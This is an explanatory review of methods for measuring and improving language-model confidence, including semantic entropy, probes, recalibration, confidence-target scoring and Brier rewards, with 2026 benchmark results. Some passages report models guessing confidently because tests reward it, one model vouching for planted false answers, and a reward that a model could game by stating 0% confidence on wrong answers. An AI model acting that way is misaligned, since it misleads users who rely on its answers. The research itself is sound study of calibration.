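Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the answers agree, the model is probably more certain than if they scatter. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a score called semantic entropy, which takes three steps:

1. The software asks the question several times, usually ten, without changing the wording.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other, so "Report it as income" and "Declare the gift as income" form one group.
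3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread across them.

Suppose seven of the ten answers tell the client to report the gift, two say she need not, and one says she must do so only if the gifts are regular. Then

$$\text{SE} = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80$$

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. An entropy based on wording would also be 2.30 if all ten were worded differently, even though seven gave the same advice. The meaning-based calculation here counts the answers in each group, so it needs only the text. The main version of the method instead weights each group by its token probabilities and performed about equally well.

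Grouping can go wrong when answers differ only in detail. "Report it" and "Report it within ten days" would fall into separate groups because the first does not imply the second, and the caseworker would see unwarranted doubt. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar case in which some answers contained a full date and others only the year. For longer texts, the software first splits a paragraph into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions.

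The more serious failure is that a model can repeat the same mistake. If it learned an outdated rule about gifts, all ten answers may state that rule, and the entropy will then be 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such errors. In Cacioli's tests, all ten samples were wrong on 36.5% of 2,000 trivia questions, though not necessarily in the same way.

Rewording the question may expose some repeated errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates mistakes that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from those that recur under every phrasing. It calls the recurring ones "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from one sample to the next.

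In the original tests, on models from 2023, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. Newer tests are less favourable. *BEACON* (2026) measured 0.60 for semantic entropy alone, and 0.82 in its best run when it combined this score with 30 others. Hayes and colleagues found that agreement methods performed close to chance on hard reasoning questions, even with more samples. The same software worked normally on short, easy questions.

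Hayes and colleagues estimate that sampling also takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a refinement that avoids most of this computation by estimating semantic entropy from the model's internal activity.

### A separate estimator

A developer can also train a separate program on answers already marked right or wrong. One kind uses the model's internal activity as input. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced an early form, in which a model learned to predict the probability that it would answer a question correctly before answering it. Researchers now often use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. Running the probe takes almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the model's internal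 activity, which most commercial providers don't give.

Some published results are very strong. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on three open models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95 for predicting, before the model wrote a word, whether it could answer correctly.

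Both studies tested their methods on an easier task than a caseworker's questions would pose. Aiersilan used different questions for training and testing but drew them from the same benchmarks. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* compared questions the model reliably got right with questions it got wrong in all eight attempts, leaving out those in between. When Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar estimator on different kinds of questions from those used in training, its accuracy fell.

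The text may also contain much of this information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes in ordinary question answering. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal activity to signals from the output raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.06. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a likely reason. A refusal is the model's own action, so the model's internal activity must reflect it, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world. For example, the model's internal activity need not reflect a change the state made to its gift rule last month.

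Another kind of estimator reads only text, so it works with commercial models. Hayes and colleagues trained one on questions and answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to estimate the probability that an answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new questions, compared with 0.61 for the models' stated confidence, and averaged 0.81 on 13 models outside its training data. A version one tenth the size was almost as good. Deleting hedges from every answer barely changed the estimator's accuracy, so it was not simply detecting hedges. It also tended to rank right answers above wrong ones when models disagreed on a question, which shows that it was not only detecting hard questions.

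A benefits office should expect the estimator to perform less well than it did in the study, because a caseworker's question has no benchmark name and none of the study's 20 benchmarks tests benefit rules. The estimator also received the names of the benchmark and the model, and without them its AUROC on the main test was 0.81.

No study compares all four methods on benefits questions. The closest comparison here is by Tao and colleagues, who ran three of the methods on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, using three sets of factual questions.

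| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | AUROC on SimpleQA | AUROC on NQ-Open | AUROC on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Stated percentage | Text | A few words | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between samples | Text | Several more answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The methods' averages over the three sets are within 0.02 of each other, so the extra samples barely improved ranking. They did improve calibration, with an ECE of 0.21 to 0.34, compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for stated percentages. But even 0.21 is a large error for a number that a caseworker might take literally.

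### Recalibration

Developers can correct confidence scores with held-out data, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong and that were not used to train the model. Suppose the model stated 95% confidence on 100 earlier benefits questions and got 70 right. The chatbot can then display 70% whenever the model states 95%.

The standard methods fit a smooth or stepped curve instead of correcting each number separately. Platt scaling, which *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses for language tasks, calculates

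$$c = \sigma(as + b)$$

where *s* is the raw score, *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the marked answers. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number, *T*. With *T* = 2, a score of 95% becomes 81%, and with *T* = 0.5 it becomes 99.7%.

These corrections can work very well on similar questions. Hayes and colleagues reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.30 to 0.03 with Platt scaling and to 0.01 with isotonic regression. As in the earlier example of ten answers, the ranking hardly improved: AUROC stayed at 0.61 with Platt scaling and rose only to 0.64 with isotonic regression. About 100 marked answers were enough to cut the ECE of their own estimator on four unfamiliar models from 0.21–0.30 to 0.08 or less.

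Confidence scores can become less reliable when a method is fitted on one set of questions and used on another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on one collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings, because the fitted *T* was below 1 and pushed scores towards the extremes. Language models have similar problems. Mistral-7B was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions after temperature scaling in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a correction fitted on school maths made a model's confidence scores on harder maths slightly worse than no correction, and the correction got worse as more school-maths examples were added. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method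 based on agreement did worse than raw token probabilities after a similar move between maths datasets.

Statisticians can sometimes compensate by giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out two conditions for this. The chance that a given kind of answer is right must stay the same, and the old data must include every kind of question that now comes up. A change in the rules on gifts would violate the first condition, and the second would fail if a caseworker started asking about housing benefits. An office would therefore need to grade new answers after each major rule change, while its staff are busy learning the new rules.

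### What retrieval adds

With retrieval, the tool fetches passages from a chosen set of documents, such as the state's benefits manual, and the model answers from them. The caseworker can see where an answer came from, and the tool can decline to answer if it finds no relevant passage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists both advantages for medical tools. Retrieval also affects confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, models' predicted probability of knowing an answer rose appropriately when the prompt included relevant source material.

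Another kind of score estimates whether a retrieved passage supports the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this by having a second model read both and applying a linear probe to that model's internal activity, so the developer needs no access to the model that wrote the answer.

But an answer can be supported by its source and still be false, as the outdated SNAP manual showed. A faithful summary of the wrong page could score 98%. Agreement between samples might not help either, because ten answers based on the same wrong page will probably agree. A correct fact that the passage doesn't contain, meanwhile, would get a low support score. A tool that displays "98% supported" should therefore name the document and its date, so that the caseworker can judge whether it is the right one.

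### From a score to a phrase

Many tools would show the caseworker a phrase such as "fairly sure" instead of a number. The software can convert the score to a phrase, or the model can write one unprompted. A phrase the model writes is useful only if the model uses it consistently.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) proposed a test of whether a model's wording matches its confidence. An answer is faithful if each statement sounds as decisive as the model is confident. Confidence is usually measured by sampling several answers and checking how well they agree. If the chatbot flatly says "report the gift" when only six of ten samples agree, the wording is too decisive.

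A model may use confidence phrases in its own way but consistently. If "fairly sure" always went with about 60% agreement between the model's samples, a tool could translate the phrase into that number. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each phrase, they calculated the model's average agreement between samples when it used that phrase, then checked how well the average predicted agreement on other answers.

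Within one set of questions, the predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, and on other sets by 0.12 to 0.29. Agreement on individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, but average agreement was similar across phrases, so "probably" and "fairly sure" often meant nearly the same thing.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from answers with no hedge. Without those answers, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. A caseworker may therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but not much from the phrase it chose. Even a perfectly matched phrase would only show how much the model's sampled answers agreed, and agreement can be high when the model repeats an error.

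Telling a model to hedge when unsure can make its hedges a better guide to whether its answers are right. Tao and colleagues used human ratings to convert hedges into scores and tested how well these separated right answers from wrong ones. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.76, 0.54 and 0.57 on the three sets of questions in the table. With the instruction, it had 0.81, 0.60 and 0.67. But the ratings make phrases look clearer than they are, because the researchers kept only 12,762 of 50,000, partly by discarding those far from the average for each level of confidence. A caseworker may well read a phrase in one of the discarded ways.

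Tian and colleagues had already shown that measured calibration depends on how a model's phrases are converted into probabilities. On science questions, ChatGPT's phrases had an ECE of 0.17 when the researchers gave each phrase the probability that people assigned to it in a survey. The ECE fell to 0.06 when they instead used how often held-out answers with that phrase were correct. This correction doesn't change how readers interpret the phrases, and they can react very differently to similar wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% of those with "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer who replaces a well-calibrated 70% with one of these phrases may therefore lose some of the accuracy gained by recalibration.

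## Rewarding models for admitting doubt: confidence targets and the Brier reward

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence scores after training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that developers could instead train models to admit doubt, but that most of the tests they use to compare models discourage it. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

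### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of questions a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits doubt. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and final models, which gives them a reason to favor models that guess.

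Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an AI grader scores replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

If the caseworker's first chatbot had declined the five questions it answered at 60% confidence, she would have received one wrong answer instead of four, but the chatbot's score on an ordinary test would have dropped from six to four.

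### Why some errors arise in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues give a separate, statistical explanation of why models make such errors in the first place. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To show that bad data is not the only cause, they assume that every statement in the collection is true.

1. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the same source as the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above some cut-off.
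2. A model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, it gives each of them too little probability. A well-fitted model still gives about the right total probability to everything below the cut-off, and most of the plausible statements there are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.
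3. Some facts follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. A model can learn spelling from other examples, but other people's birthdays reveal nothing about the birthday of someone missing from the text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The result is a lower limit on the share of errors in what the model writes:

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{sorting error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

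Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of false ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration at the cut-off. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is small because there are many wrong dates. Pretraining also tends to make *δ* small.

A method devised by Alan Turing estimates how many facts the model has never seen. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Capital cities appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

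Local office procedures may be rare in training data, like birthdays and unlike capitals, which would fit the poor results on such questions in Vals AI's SNAP test. But rarity can't explain every hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models often invent academic references even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places. They suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do.

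The argument also doesn't cover the outdated age limit in the caseworker's first question. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory defines a fact as anything in the source of the training text, even if it is out of date. The newer version counts falsehoods as errors but assumes that the training text contains none, and treats errors copied from the text as a separate cause.

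The lower limit also applies only to models that are well calibrated in this narrow sense. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict ordinary text very poorly. Later training can therefore teach a model to decline to answer, provided developers reward it for doing so.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a scoring rule to the questions in existing tests. The tester picks a confidence target *t* and tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *q* is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

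$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

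Under this rule, the caseworker's chatbot would score 6 − 12 = −6 for answering all ten questions. If it declined the five at 60%, it would score 4 − 3 = 1, so the more cautious behaviour now scores higher.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some human exams. The new part is telling the model the penalty, which the *Nature* paper calls an "open rubric". A single model can then do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it declines to answer. With a hidden penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and developers can keep arguing about the right level.

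The right confidence target depends on the use. As the *Nature* paper notes, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A general test has to pick arbitrary targets, but a benefits office that uses a tool for one job could set a target based on how much a wrong answer would harm its clients.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. Its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model would get as many right and as few wrong as possible, but people often quote only the share a model gets right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models. The last two rows of this table apply the penalties to the post's figures.

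| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Even so, GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 54% of the questions it attempted, and with either penalty it would have scored higher by declining every question.

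The *Nature* paper reports another such comparison. Without any stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When both models were told that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers was right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

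The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice, then declines if the two answers disagree. For Grok 4, this cut wrong answers from about 47% to 15%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 36%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

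When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty. However, when there was no penalty, they used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

When told the penalty, the models generally declined more often as the target rose, but without the extra check, all four still scored below zero at targets of 0.75 and 0.9. A benefits office therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 75% sure" alone.

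### The Brier reward

A more direct approach is to make honest confidence part of what the model learns. Many recent models go through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing for the same reason as most tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state a probability *p* that its answer was right, and subtracted the squared error of that probability, the quantity averaged in the Brier score:

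$$R = z - (p - z)^2$$

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If the answer's true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward works out as

$$q - \left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term disappears when *p* = *q*, so a model can't gain by overstating or understating its confidence. The remaining term, *q*², grows with *q*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose its best answer to a benefits question has a 70% chance of being right. It earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, but 0.43 if it states 95%.

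Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training only penalised the squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that response earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt earns on average. Not every proper scoring rule could replace the squared error. With the logarithmic score, for example, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

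Training with the Brier reward is equivalent to rewarding a model for its average score across all confidence targets from 0 to 1. In an equivalent form of the *Nature* paper's rule, a right answer earns 1, declining earns the target *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence *p* is above *t*, its average score over all targets is *p* + (1 − *p*²)/2 for a right answer and (1 − *p*²)/2 for a wrong one. In both cases, this equals half of Damani's reward, plus 1/2.

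Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require combining facts from two passages. Each question came with eight passages, but the researchers had removed one of the two necessary passages from a third of the questions and both from another third. This is much like what happens when a caseworker's tool searches the manual and misses the relevant page. They tested the model on similar questions and on six different datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

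| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Brier reward added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large, and a benefits question would probably be unfamiliar. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained on maths instead. The calibration error was 0.10 rather than 0.26 on maths and 0.25 rather than 0.49 elsewhere, though accuracy on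 the unfamiliar questions was 1.6 points lower than with the ordinary reward.

Most of the improvement came from the reward and little from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage lowered its ECE on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward reached 0.09 even without such an analysis.

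One weakness of the Brier reward is that a model can learn only from the confidence percentages it states during training. Wang and colleagues found that small models rarely state less than 50%, and that this remains true after training with the Brier reward. After such training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

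To fix this, they train the model on examples of low confidence before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and set a target for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then train on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, without teaching the model to copy the reasoning in wrong answers. With this extra stage, ECE after training with the Brier reward fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar questions. AUROC on the unfamiliar questions rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely but was little better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

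### Preference training and hedging

Training on people's ratings may discourage hedging, because raters may prefer replies that sound sure. *Relying on the Unreliable*, the source of the "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" figures above, also examined collections of such ratings and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on these ratings would learn to leave out hedges, including useful ones.

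The evidence on calibration is less specific. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. But these charts cover only the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the model hedged less in conversation. Damani and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models that began well calibrated tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning.

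Training on ratings can also make models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces hallucinations such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If raters could see whether an answer was correct and were told to mark down confident errors, the same training might well encourage hedging.

### Would users accept "I don't know"?

Wei Xing, who works on AI at the University of Sheffield, thinks OpenAI's remedy would ruin ChatGPT. In *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, Xing argues that measuring confidence takes much more computation than guessing and that business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations. According to a summary of the essay, *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, users accustomed to confident answers would probably leave if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions.

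The extra computation required depends on the method. The check in the *Nature* experiment requires three calls to the model instead of one. In Damani and colleagues' tests on familiar questions, the model trained with the Brier reward used an average of 113 tokens to give an answer and a percentage, compared with 92 for the ordinarily trained model's answer. Adding a full analysis of its uncertainty brought the total to 249. OpenAI also argues that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly, since a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language.

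The prediction about users is harder to dismiss, at least for consumer chatbots. Xing offers a forecast rather than data, but a company that loses customers to a more confident rival will respond without waiting for research. A benefits office has different incentives because it has to deal with some of the consequences when a client gets a wrong answer. Besides declining to answer, a tool can ask for the client's age, leave out a doubtful detail or show the answer with a low confidence percentage. Kalai and colleagues think that withholding the answer may be better for users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

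They also concede that ordinary tests, which state no confidence target, are closer to real use, because people rarely state one when they ask a question. A caseworker won't type a penalty rule after every question, although the maker of her tool could add one to its hidden instructions.

### What developers and test-makers have adopted

Some developers and test-makers now count wrong answers separately, but the changes are piecemeal. The *Nature* paper attributes a "net score" to Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank right answers first, then no answer, then wrong answers, but don't specify how far apart they are.

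The company Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy in its AA-Omniscience test. GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the test in April 2026, according to the website Live in the Future. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer almost nine times out of ten instead of declining, which the accuracy score alone does not show.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error, but its main score is accuracy. Kalai and colleagues warn that a model that is always wrong could get a perfect calibration score. They also found that SimpleQA accuracy was still a common headline figure, citing Google's launch of Gemini 3.

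Wang and colleagues compared five variants of calibration rewards, but on small open models, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. The model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed leave out calibration, so a benefits office can't use them to tell whether training has made a model's confidence more accurate. The office could instead test each tool on a hundred of its own questions with known answers and subtract three points for every wrong reply.

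## How well commercial models know when they are wrong: tests from 2026

Outside researchers have supplied some of the information missing from developers' own reports. In the tests they published in 2026, models were usually overconfident in their answers, but the degree of overconfidence varied widely with the questions.

### Six question sets and a life table

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which leaves less room to pick out striking results afterwards. They classed five models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

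On most questions, each model reasoned briefly, answered and stated the probability that it was right. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a probability for every option. The models were prompted to give "an honest reflection" of how likely they believed they were to be right. The table shows the study's results averaged over the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
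| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a US college admission test | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging an answer supplied by the researchers | 69% | 52% |

The study's main figures are 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Weighting the table by the number of questions lowers them to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

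That average combines overconfidence and underconfidence. On the reading questions, o3 was right 98% of the time, but its stated confidence was 76%. On the logic puzzles, seven models were right 29% to 45% of the time, with stated confidence between 64% and 90%. The other four were right at least 95% of the time. The larger Llama model was right on 38% of the puzzles with a stated confidence of about 90%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 97% with a stated confidence of 98%.

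The HaluEval test most closely resembles a caseworker asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" The prompt presented each answer as the model's own and asked only how likely it was to be right. The answers actually came from a dataset, and about half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 rated them 96% likely to be right on average, so its reassurance would have been almost useless. The average for o3 was 54%, close to the actual share of correct answers.

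In people, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy guide to accuracy, so that accuracy changes more than confidence does as questions get harder or easier. But logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same.

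A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and the age they have already reached, for example a man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. No one has to wait for the man to die, because US Social Security life tables give the chance of death at every age. For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, the true probability is

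$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

*S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone of that sex and starting age lives to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that they then die at that age. The researchers could therefore compare each stated probability with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. They could also calculate the best achievable score on each question, which averaged 56.8%, and use it to measure difficulty.

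With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and had a 92.0% chance. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but by much less than their chance of being right did.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. The researchers also calculated how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A value near 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a value near 1 means that it hardly falls. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

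Some models may have memorised the life tables. An AI judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Removing every answer with any sign of this did not eliminate the hard-easy effect, but it left those three models with 45 or fewer answers each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence because it showed clear use of the tables in only one of 751 answers and still had an ECE of only 0.04.

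It is less certain that reasoning itself caused the advantage. The chat group includes older and much smaller models, and the advantage did not appear on every task. Claude Sonnet 4 had the worst calibration of all 11 models on HaluEval, and both Sonnet models were badly overconfident on the logic puzzles.

When cleaning the data, the researchers also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" because their plan had no rule for scoring them, although a caseworker would want to see such replies. They then kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

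### Questions that no one could answer from memory

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, covers newer models and keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models were told to give their confidence as a percentage, with 25 meaning a random guess. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

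| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard setting) | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Their comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this only weakly, because the two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places and the difference in ECE is within the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are stronger evidence that accuracy does not guarantee calibration. They were almost equally accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was twice as large. An office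 choosing between them on accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than someone would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, behind the older Gemini 2.5 models. Most of its answers had a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and the answers above 80% were often wrong. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family and generation.

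On the unknowable questions, stronger models usually gave a confidence of about 25%, which is correct for a guess. They were right more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident, possibly because some wrong options were easier to rule out than the question-writer intended. Good models can therefore give a low number when they cannot know the answer, at least when the prompt explains what the number means. This is encouraging for workplaces such as a benefits office, where a worker might ask what a colleague promised a client by phone last week.

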